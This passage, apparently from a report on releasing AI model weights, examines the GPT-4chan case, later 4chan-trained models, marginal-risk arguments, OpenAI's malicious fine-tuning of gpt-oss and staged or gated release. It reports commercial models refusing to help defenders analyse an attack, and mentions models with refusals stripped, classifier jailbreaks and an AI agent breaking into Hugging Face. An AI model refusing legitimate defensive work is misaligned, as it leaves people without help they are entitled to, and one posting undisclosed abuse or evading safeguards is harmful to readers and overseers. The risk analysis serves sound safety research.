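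The host first decided to keep the model up. In the discussion that KCramer had opened, Delangue explained that after much internal debate the company had set two conditions. The model card and video had to warn clearly about the model's problems, and the widget that let visitors try the model on the page had to be off. He thought researchers would benefit from seeing what such training data does to a model, and from studying forums that are already in many large models' training data.

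Commenters quickly pointed out that switching off the widget stopped visitors from generating offensive replies one at a time, but left the weights available to anyone who wanted to generate thousands, as Kilcher had just done. One commenter suggested disabling downloads until the gate was ready. Hugging Face instead hurriedly released the gate on 7 June and applied it to GPT-4chan. The same day, Vice reported that Delangue had blocked all downloads.

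Kilcher then asked what he could do to make the model available again. Posting as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, he said the company could refuse to host the model or attach any warning or registration requirement it liked. But he objected to two proposed terms, one prohibiting all experiments with humans and the other defining misuse by the rules of other websites.

A staff member replied that the company's priorities were to support open and reproducible research, to limit the spread of racist, sexist and similar content that directly hurts people, and to work with the developer and the community. The company had first tried to cooperate by asking for changes to the page, but time ran out. It then had to choose between reproducibility and preventing harm, and decided that preventing harm mattered more.

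Hugging Face eventually decided to block the model indefinitely. It had found no licence or gate that "would ensure others use the model exclusively for research purposes". Staff added that they should have asked Kilcher to delay the release while they thought through the trade-offs.

Hugging Face had good reason to distrust a gating feature it had finished that week, but no gate on downloadable weights can pass its test because, as Solaiman pointed out, approved users can share the file. Taken literally, the test would rule out every open-weight model of this kind, however careful its creator. Medical databases operate with some risk that approved users will share the data. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, had recommended them to Hugging Face as an example to follow. Applicants describe their research and sign an agreement, and for one database they must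 also pass a course in research ethics.

By the time of the block, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Kurenkov thinks it is clear that the downloaders were not academics. That is probably true of most of them, but he offers no evidence about who they were. The block did stop people who would have followed the rules. One user who wanted the model for research complained as soon as access was restricted, and Kilcher said that many researchers were asking him to run tests for them.

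When Kilcher asked whether he could link to another download source from the model's page, Hugging Face staff refused because that would defeat the purpose of the block. They also told him to remove a paragraph that helped people verify copies from elsewhere. They let him keep a link to the project's own website, whose contents they did not control. Later, a Californian company, Cynthia Systems, announced in the same discussion that it would make backup copies of models that platforms might consider inappropriate. It said it was exploring using GPT-4chan to build a hate speech detector.

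The staff member who announced the block let Kilcher decide whether to keep the page, but personally hoped it would stay public, without the weights, to preserve the discussion. Hugging Face still listed the page on Kilcher's profile in April 2025.

### Consent and review

Kilcher's main critics did not object to everything he did.

| Act | Oakden-Rayner | Liang and Reich's statement | Hugging Face |
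|---|---|---|---|
| Training on /pol/ posts | Nothing wrong with it | Can be reasonable | Useful to researchers |
| Posting through undisclosed bots | Breach of research ethics | Condemned | "pretty bad and inappropriate" |
| Publishing the weights | Only for registered researchers | No separate verdict | Allowed, then gated, then blocked |

Oakden-Rayner based her objection on the norms of medicine, which adopted strict rules on human research after a long history of abuse. Researchers must normally get their subjects' consent and an ethics board's approval. Kilcher had neither, and Oakden-Rayner believed that many of the people reading his bots' posts were teenagers, on a site with known risks of radicalisation. She argued that no ethics board would have approved the experiment.

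Kilcher replied in a message to Vice that he made YouTube videos and did not work in academia. He called the project "a prank and light-hearted trolling". As Vee notes, he worked on it outside any institution, so no ethics board had authority over him. But the project resembled research. Kurenkov read its public chat and found that an early aim had been a paper on whether 4chan users could tell the bots from people. Kilcher dropped the paper but still ran the experiment. If research ethics apply only to people who call their work research, anyone can avoid them by calling the work something else.

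The objection also applies more clearly to the bots than to the weights. Consent protects participants in a study, and the people whom a stranger might later harass with GPT-4chan were not participants. Oakden-Rayner therefore relied on a different medical practice for the weights, the controlled sharing of sensitive material. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, she also described Hugging Face as a "model custodian" that should review models for possible harm and put the harmful ones behind usage agreements.

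After the exchange with Kilcher, Oakden-Rayner received transphobic and otherwise hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned. A shared norm depends on colleagues being willing to criticise one another in public, and such abuse makes them less willing.

### The defence of open research

Kilcher argued that the bots changed nothing. Users of /pol/ expect bots and foul language, he said, and his bots were milder than the people there. He defended releasing the weights on similar grounds, challenging critics to name a harm that other free models could not also cause. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that waiting for a documented injury missed the point when the harm was so easy to foresee.

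Other defenders focused more on principle. In the discussion that ykilcher started, one user compared the model to a knife, which can hurt or protect, and warned that policing such tools would stifle the open research that moves the world forward. Some supporters on Twitter thought the project would raise awareness of what language models could already do. Another supporter hoped that "safety people" would not bully independent researchers into silence.

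A better argument for open research than the knife comparison is that people who build hate speech filters often need more examples than they can collect, and a model that writes convincing abuse can supply them. Kurenkov accepts this and cites four earlier papers whose researchers generated hate speech for that purpose. None of those teams released a model trained to produce it. One team made ToxiGen, the test set that Li and colleagues later used on their 4chan models. That team publicly weighed the possible misuse of its methods against the benefit to content moderation, and asked people to fill in a form before getting the data. So in 2022, researchers in this field already shared methods and data, with some control, but withheld the generator. Kilcher departed from this practice, which nobody had written down as a rule.

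### The statement of 21 June

Percy Liang and Rob Reich, professors at Stanford, circulated a statement titled *Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan* on 21 June. Liang had called for community norms on releasing models a month earlier, in the paper with Bommasani and others that divided release into four questions. He and Reich conceded that the field still had no such norms, but argued that its members must condemn clearly irresponsible practice. By 5 July the statement had 360 signatories, among them Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

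Liang and Reich objected that Kilcher had deceptively posted tens of thousands of hateful messages without disclosing that a bot wrote them. They accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on toxic speech, for instance to detect or understand it, but they judged that Kilcher's decision to deploy the bot failed any test of reasonableness and deserved censure.

The signatories mentioned the model's release only in passing, when quoting Kilcher's description of it as a prank, and gave no view on whether he should have restricted access to the weights or published them at all. Vee nevertheless describes the statement as a censure of the release. The statement sets a narrower precedent, that nobody should secretly use a hate speech model on the public. It does not expressly condemn a creator who uploads such a model but never runs a bot.

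Two of the signatories, Antonis Papasavva and Savvas Zannettou, had helped to compile the dataset that Kilcher used. Anyone with some skill could use it to do what he had done, as Kurenkov, who also signed, notes in his own article. Papasavva and Zannettou's position is consistent if Kilcher was wrong to post the model's output on 4chan, but it would be harder to defend if he was wrong to give strangers the means to automate hate speech.

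Dustin Tran, a senior researcher at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan but disliked the letter. According to Analytics India Magazine, he said that condemning a single independent researcher in this way "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Hundreds of people from well-known institutions had indeed signed a letter against one man, but the letter concerned the bots, which Kilcher alone had run. Tran's complaint would be stronger if the letter had been about the model's weights, since others had supplied the base model, the data and the hosting.

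Vee raises the more serious difficulty that the signatories spoke for an "AI community", but by 2022 thousands of people outside universities and large companies could fine-tune a model with free tools. These people had not agreed to the signatories' norms and did not need the signatories' approval to get a job or publish. Losing standing among professors is a weak penalty for someone whose audience is on YouTube, where Kilcher's video became his fifth most viewed.

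### Later models trained on 4chan

Three later projects show how little the case constrained other creators. All of them published on Hugging Face.

| Models | 4chan data | Warning | Access terms | Last confirmed on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4chan 8B and 24B | Mostly posts from 2023, without /pol/ | Research only; moderate replies before posting them | No gate on the 24B model; MIT licence | May 2026 (24B) |
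| Assistant_Pepe 8B, 32B and 70B | Derived from 4chan; boards not named | None about hate speech on the 70B model's card | No gate on the 70B model's card; Llama 3.1 or Apache 2.0 licence | July 2026 (copy of 70B) |
| Yotsuba 7B | More than 2 million /pol/ threads | Hateful and disturbing content | Case-by-case approval; custom licence | August 2026 |

(The numbers in the names are billions of parameters.)

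The first of these creators, v2ray, treated the name of Kilcher's model as a selling point. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray said that there had been no serious 4chan models for a long time and that it was fun to talk to an imitation of the site without visiting it. v2ray noted that the training data excluded /pol/ but did not say why. The reason may have been ethical concern, a precaution against another block, or just which posts were available.

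The terms for v2ray's *GPT4chan 24B* are partly a joke. Under the model card, users agree to donate their souls and accept that every bad output is their own doing. They also promise not to use the model for "dead internet theory", the idea that bots have replaced most people online. This in effect prohibits what Kilcher did, but nobody could enforce it. The restriction to research is just as weak, because the model's MIT licence allows almost any use. In March 2025 the page showed 235 downloads in the previous month. By then another creator had used v2ray's dataset to build *GPT4chan 8B sft ultrachat*, with the warning that a model trained on 4chan "will act in a certain way".

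A creator called SicariusSicariiStuff published the smallest of the Assistant_Pepe models on 14 January 2026, according to *Assistant_Pepe_8B* (2026), a listing by Featherless, which sells access to the series. AI-Radar describes the model's training data as an extended dataset derived from 4chan. The model was built on an "abliterated" one, meaning that someone had already removed its tendency to refuse requests. SicariusSicariiStuff released the 70B version on 23 March and the 32B version on 2 May.

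In the card for SicariusSicariiStuff's *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026), the creator lists the intended use as "Shitposting, General Tasks" (posting deliberately crude or absurd messages, plus general use) and the censorship level as "Almost none". The creator also celebrates the model's first place in its size class on the UGI benchmark, which gives higher scores to models that combine ability with a willingness to answer anything. People who follow that ranking consider a model worse if it refuses requests. Creators like this one do have peers whose opinion matters, but those peers reward the opposite of what Liang and Reich's signatories wanted.

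It would be unfair to treat either series as a repeat of GPT-4chan. v2ray left out the board that made the original notorious, SicariusSicariiStuff does not say which boards the data came from, and neither creator reports measurements of hate speech. There is no evidence that either ran undisclosed bots. Neither creator put the models behind an access gate, which some critics had wanted in 2022, but no rule required one.

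Yotsuba is much closer to the original GPT-4chan, and its creator, frzr-labs, took far more care. frzr-labs trained it on the same corpus and presents it as an improved version. It offers the weights only to "verifiably legitimate researchers, institutions and safety engineering teams", and lets other people try the model on its own website. The licence forbids posting the output in public or sending it to anyone who has not consented, and users may not pass on the weights without the recipient's informed consent. These terms address most of the objections to Kilcher. The model's page showed six downloads in a month.

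The developer has also published an add-on, *Yotsuba SASA hate speech*, that steers the model away from hate speech while it generates text. The add-on is meant to suppress attacks on protected groups but leave ordinary swearing alone. frzr-labs warns that it may miss coded language and mistake legitimate political discussion for hate. It works like the steering that Li and colleagues tested, and anyone with the weights can likewise leave it off.

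In 2022 Hugging Face had concluded that no gate was good enough for a model trained on these posts. In August 2026 it was hosting one behind a gate that the creator had set up, with no visible notice explaining why the earlier reasoning no longer applied. Someone whom frzr-labs turns away could instead fine-tune Qwen 2.5 on the same posts. frzr-labs restricts access to its own version of the training data, but Papasavva and colleagues had made the original public, and a user called kjj0 had put a copy on Hugging Face, *4chanpol*, which was openly listed in August 2024.

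## The argument that the harm would have happened anyway

The commonest defence of releasing a harmful model is that people could do the same harm without it. The argument runs in three steps:

1. Existing tools can already do the harm.
2. This model therefore adds no harm worth counting.
3. Releasing a model that adds no harm worth counting is permissible.

Kilcher used the argument to defend GPT-4chan in the discussion that KCramer opened. He challenged Oakden-Rayner to name "an actual, concrete instance of harm" that resulted from the model's availability and that nobody could have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words".

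The argument is sometimes sound. If a model only repeats information about a virus that can be found in an encyclopedia, withholding the model protects nobody. But each step of the argument can fail.

### What "already possible" leaves out

A harm can be possible with existing tools and still be slow, expensive or difficult to cause. Kilcher's claim about existing tools was true for skilled, patient people but much less true for everyone else. A list of swear words cannot read a post and reply to it. GPT-J can, but anyone who wanted it to sound like /pol/ had to fine-tune it first. Once Kilcher had uploaded his model's weights, other people could skip those months of work. One commenter thought that the model's "exceptional tendency" to produce abusive content set it apart from most others.

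A new tool can add to the risk of misuse even when an equally capable one already exists. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) ask when a company could weaken its safeguards to match a competitor's without increasing the total risk of misuse. For the risk not to increase, abusers would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers doubt that abusers always know their options or can switch easily, and they think a second model would probably be of some extra use. The same conditions apply to a creator who releases a new model because a similar one exists.

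### Harm without a traceable instance

Kilcher's demand for a concrete instance of harm is hard to meet even when the harm is real. KCramer guessed from only four tries of the demo that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' 30,000 posts were toxic. Even an exact count would not identify a reader hurt by a particular post.

The absence of documented misuse is weak evidence that a model is harmless. Tse and colleagues point out that once a model's weights are public, developers cannot trace misuse back to its source, and users can strip out any built-in label that marks the model's output. If 14 of the people who downloaded GPT-4chan each used it to post 50 insults a day, strangers would receive 700 insults a day, and few could tell that a model had written them, let alone which model.

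Meta adopted a similarly demanding test for catastrophic risks. In the framework that Williams and colleagues examined, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a dangerous scenario would not occur without that model. If two companies each released a model that could enable the scenario, neither model would meet a literal reading of the test, because the other would still be available. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test.

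### Who has to prove it

Kilcher also put the burden of proof on his critics. In his favour, nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm, so requiring creators to prove it would prevent every release. But the creator can test a model before release, whereas critics usually see it only afterwards, when people have already made copies. Oakden-Rayner thought the critics had met their burden anyway, because Kilcher's bots had demonstrated the risk.

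A fair division of work would have creators compare a model with existing tools before they publish it, and critics explain how someone could use it to do harm. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technologies such as web search. One of its examples is digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The paper's 25 authors included Percy Liang and staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all had a stake in open release.

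| Step | Question | Answer for altered NCII |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of public figures or people they know |
| Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models? | People have long used Photoshop; one Telegram bot made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Existing defences | What limits that harm? | Platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removals, but the software is already widespread |
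| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | People can fine-tune them to depict a specific person, after which non-experts can use them; there are documented victims |
| New defences | Can society adapt? | General image models run on a phone and are too widespread to stop; hosts can remove models tailored to NCII |
| Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Released models will stay in use, and abusers can move to small or encrypted platforms |

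Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose a considerable marginal risk here. Kilcher's challenge would not have revealed this risk, since Photoshop could already produce such images. The framework reveals it because it also covers how much easier the new tool makes the abuse and how many more people can use it.

The same steps gave a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use open models to find and fix the flaws first. That assessment dates from February 2024 and relied on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so a developer releasing a model today would have to repeat it.

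Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They considered these studies insufficient by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. An incomplete study doesn't prove safety either, although people who favour release can easily read it that way.

A low marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to publish a model. As its creators acknowledge, the framework has no method for weighing risks against benefits, or against the downsides of not releasing a model. It also covers only known kinds of misuse.

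### When everyone else is doing it

The last step of the argument, from "adds no harm" to "permissible", is a moral claim that people reject in other fields. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine, but some courts would still hold every company liable. The essay *marginal risk is bs* similarly argues that if a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, discovering a second, equally careless laboratory would not excuse the first.

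These comparisons do not fit every release. The second laboratory doubles the number of places from which a pandemic could start, but a second copy of a freely available file may add no risk. If it adds none, withholding it hinders researchers without protecting anyone. The asbestos case is a better guide when several creators contribute to a harm they could have prevented together.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem that arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, when each acts on personal judgement, someone will tend to take the action more often than is good, because only one person has to underestimate the harm. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

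Suppose that 20 groups have each trained a model like Bramble, and that releasing any of these models would do more harm than good. Each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging release safe, independently of the others. Each therefore has a 90% chance of holding back, so the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance that at least one group releases its model is about 88%, even though every group is careful and right nine times out of ten.

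The curse also makes the defence of release more tempting, because each group can truthfully say that its own restraint would hardly matter. If one of the 20 groups decides never to publish, the chance of a release falls only from 87.8% to 86.5%. But if the groups agreed to publish only when a majority thought it safe, the chance of a mistaken release would drop below one in a million.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in this way. A majority vote is one simple way to apply it. Voting helps much less if the groups all make the same mistake, for instance because they rely on the same flawed benchmark. If their errors were perfectly shared, a bad release would happen 10% of the time whether the groups voted or each decided alone.

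A critic replies in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. By the same arithmetic, one willing group is enough to bring about a *beneficial* release that 19 others wrongly oppose. The case for conformity is stronger for releasing weights than for most actions, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

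In 2022 a forum post linking to the Vice report on GPT-4chan described the episode as a case study in the unilateralist's curse. The description fits in one respect, because other research teams had withheld such models and Kilcher could release his without anyone's agreement.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI took on the burden of proof itself before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model for harm to learn what an attacker could do with it. The assumed attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

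The team rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. To make it better at biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. They also trained a version on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. They compared the resulting models with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

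| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four outside biology tests, average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
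| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions behind the decision to release gpt-oss. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. An internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's score.

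This argument is much better than Kilcher's because OpenAI tested a version of its own model without safeguards against its rivals' models. It fine-tuned only its own model for harm, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Other weaknesses make the attack look less dangerous than it might be. The team gave the model fairly simple tools, and most of the questions were harmless stand-ins. Some scores were also uncertain by several points, and OpenAI was judging its own product.

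Whether a model reaches "High" capability matters because comparing it with other models cannot show that any of them is safe. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the best models, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on the test of laboratory know-how. A new model could match them on such a test and still be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk, and that this was acceptable partly because the model's absolute capability was below the "High" threshold.

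### Whom withholding delays

Comparisons between AI models do not show who would benefit from a release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies this question with a mathematical model of welfare (total benefit to society minus total harm). In its scenario, a laboratory already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

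Commey distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal a model or find another one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many people who maintain software, often with little money. If the laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute and find one after a random time. Each group has a constant chance of success per unit of time, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ. Commey's illustrative values of λ are 0.95 a year for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

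The capability that immediate release adds for a group, measured at a later time *t*, is

added capability = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λ*t*) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute after time *t*. If *q* is 1 for every group and *t* is one year, release adds about 0.50 for defenders, 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries, and nearly 1 for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no alternative. On these assumptions, withholding the model delays opportunistic attackers most and sophisticated adversaries least, with defenders in between.

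The order can change. If defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries do, or if the model is far more useful for attack, release gives adversaries the larger gain. The defenders' gain also does not by itself justify release. Commey ranks the four policies with a broader sum:

welfare = ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) [benefits(*t*) − harm(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

The model adds up benefits minus harm over time, discounts later years at a rate ρ, and subtracts a one-off term *I* for irreversible losses, such as those from weights that cannot be recalled. Harm grows as attackers' capabilities outgrow defenders', and opportunistic misuse adds to it.

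With Commey's starting values, giving defenders a head start of about 1.7 years was slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%.

Commey chose the ranges and nobody has measured the real values, so these figures are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The model is more useful for showing which facts matter. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

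That result counts against the usual defence of models trained on toxic data. A state agency that wants to flood a forum with abuse can fine-tune its own model. A public GPT-4chan gives a new ability mostly to people who could not have made the model themselves, and withholding it delays them most. Withholding it also delays researchers who build hate speech filters, but the creator can give them access individually.

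Examples of defenders being delayed are easier to find in computer security. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Commey cautions that the case does not show that publishing more weights would have prevented the break-in.

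### The rising baseline

The baseline of "existing tools" changes over time. Commey cites July 2026 measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute in which leading open-weight models matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in the institute's tests from the first nine months of 2025. A capability that only closed models have today may be freely available within a year, and the next creator can then cite it as part of the baseline.

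Suppose experts score 60 on a test of dangerous knowledge and the best open-weight model scores 40. Developers agree that a new model is safe to release if it scores no more than three points above the best public one. After ten releases the best score could be 70, well above the experts, and nobody would have broken the rule. A developer with a model that scores 46 could also release a version that scores 43 first. *marginal risk is bs* objects that a developer can pass any such test by taking smaller steps, and adds that total risk rises faster when several developers do this at once.

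*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* proposes that developers state which of two baselines they use when they report a model's marginal risk. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it rises as riskier models are released. Developers were inconsistent about which they meant, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the inconsistency as unresolved.

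Large companies have adopted policies under which the level of risk they accept can change with competitors' models. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's 2023 policy had allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", but a 2024 revision relaxed that condition. OpenAI attached more conditions, saying it would lower its safeguards only if it had rigorously confirmed that a competitor lacked comparable ones, publicly acknowledged the change, judged that overall risk would not meaningfully increase and stayed more protective than the competitor.

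OpenAI's conditions would slow a race to the bottom but not prevent one, because a developer that only has to be more protective than another can weaken its safeguards when the other does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count competitors' expected models as part of the risk that would exist anyway, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered Google DeepMind's score for allowing deployment to be justified by comparing risk with competitors' models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing an open-weight model with the developer's own previous release, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

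Developers recognise the problem too. In the paper that supported the release of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to high or critical levels even if no single release added much. They recommend judging absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped to write, want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. But they also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. As that frontier rises, the same model would come to qualify for lighter checks without being any safer.

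A fixed limit would stop the baseline from shifting with each release, because a model above the limit would be unacceptable regardless of what competitors had published. No such limit exists for models trained to produce abuse. In 2022 Kilcher compared GPT-4chan with GPT-2, GPT-J and a list of swear words. After Hugging Face restricted the model, a user uploaded a copy of the weights to the Internet Archive. The next creator can therefore use GPT-4chan as the baseline and argue that a more fluent model adds very little.

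## Staged and restricted release

A creator who cannot tell how much risk a model adds can stage or restrict its release rather than publish it in full or withhold it. The creator can release a weaker version first, give access to only a few people, or let people use the model without giving them the weights. OpenAI made this approach famous with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026 the leading American developers applied it to their strongest models, in some cases because the US government had asked or ordered them to.

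### The forms of restriction

A staged release happens in steps, with time or tests between them. At each step, the creator can release a larger model, admit more users or give users more access. Structured access, gating and permanent withholding also restrict a release, but they don't require a timetable.

| Form | What the creator does | What the creator controls | What escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
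| Staging by size | Publishes a small version, then larger ones | How capable a model strangers have at each step | Every version already published |
| Staging by circle | Gives the same model to more people at each step | Who gets access first | Whatever those people pass on |
| Staging by strength | Offers a text box, then an API, then fine-tuning, then weights | How far outsiders can alter the model | Everything after the weights are out |
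| Structured access | Runs the model and answers requests | Each request, account and update | Output that people already have |
| Gating of downloads | Asks for identity, agreement or approval before sending the weights | Who gets the file from the official page | Later copying |
| Permanent withholding | Keeps the model private, perhaps publishing a paper | All use of the model, barring theft | What others build themselves |

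Creators often combine these forms, and they are supposed to learn something from each step about the next. Suppose the Bramble group publishes a small version of its model and sees no misuse for six months. That is reassuring only if the small version was good enough to be worth misusing. If it wrote insults too clumsy for any harasser to bother posting, the group has learned little about how people would use a larger, more fluent version.

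Structured access gives a developer the most control, but only if the developer monitors how people use the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how Anthropic guards a public model with dangerous computer security skills. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block those that look harmful. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic adds a safety margin by setting them to block many requests that are probably harmless. A user who finds a jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards, will then usually get no further than requests within that margin. A wider margin also means that honest users are refused more often. Anthropic also requires the model's customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse the classifiers missed.

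### How gating works on a host

Gating tries to keep some of this control over a model that people can download. On Hugging Face it works as follows:

1. The creator switches on access requests in the model's settings and chooses automatic or manual approval.
2. A visitor who wants the weights logs in, agrees to share a username and email address, accepts the terms and answers any questions the creator has added, such as the name of an employer or the purpose of the work.
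3. Under automatic approval, the host admits the visitor at once. Under manual approval, the creator reads the request and accepts or rejects it.
4. When the visitor tries to download a file, the host checks whether the account is on the approved list and, if so, sends the file.
5. The creator can later remove the account from the list, which blocks further downloads.

Automatic approval is little more than a registration form. Manual approval can be much stricter, but the host checks its list of approved accounts only when someone downloads the model. The file itself has no access controls, so removing an account from the list does not affect copies the user has already saved.

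One approved user can end the restriction by uploading the model's weights somewhere else. Suppose each approved user has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, whether on principle, through carelessness or because of a stolen password. With 20 users, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. With 500 users, it is about 92%. Restricted access is therefore most reliable with a small group, but keeping the group small gives up most of the benefits of publishing weights.

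The gate that Hugging Face improvised for GPT-4chan had this weakness, and Ranke-4B's planned access for researchers would share it if the team gives them the model files. Gates still deter casual visitors and produce a list of users' names. Researchers who have signed an agreement backed by their universities also have something to lose by breaking it.

### GPT-2, OPT-175B and LLaMA

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, and gave several universities early access to larger versions so they could study the risks. On 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement, it published the full model.

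OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its research partners had found that people considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million version, and that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone. The lack of misuse may mean that staging gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous. It is hard to tell which, because OpenAI had no unstaged release of GPT-2 for comparison. In any case, OpenAI was losing control over whether the model became available, because two Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

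In May 2022, Meta restricted who could download its largest language model, OPT-175B, instead of setting a timetable for its release. Only approved researchers at universities, companies, governments and civil society groups could have it, but anyone could download the smaller models in the OPT series. Researchers who built Alpa, a tool for running large models, soon let the public prompt a copy they hosted, without sharing the weights.

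Meta released LLaMA on similar terms on 24 February 2023, approving researchers case by case. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not stop them spreading. A leaked copy of LLaMA was much easier to use than one of OPT-175B would have been. OPT-175B's weights take up about 350 gigabytes, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory. The smallest LLaMA model needed about 14 gigabytes, and hobbyists had it running on laptops within days of the leak. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone who accepted a licence download LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

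Several companies withheld models that imitate a person's voice because they worried about impersonation. Microsoft described VALL-E, which needed a three-second recording, in January 2023 but did not release it. Meta kept Voicebox private that June, and OpenAI limited Voice Engine to a few partners in March 2024. The companies' own models stayed private, but the capability became public within months of Microsoft's paper. By August 2023 an independent developer had used the paper to build and publish a working version of a VALL-E model, and the start-up Coqui released the weights of its own voice-cloning model that autumn.

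### Mythos and the defenders' head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company worried that attackers would use it to exploit those flaws, so it first gave access to people who could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It kept the weights and gave partners access through interfaces, which combined staging by circle with structured access.

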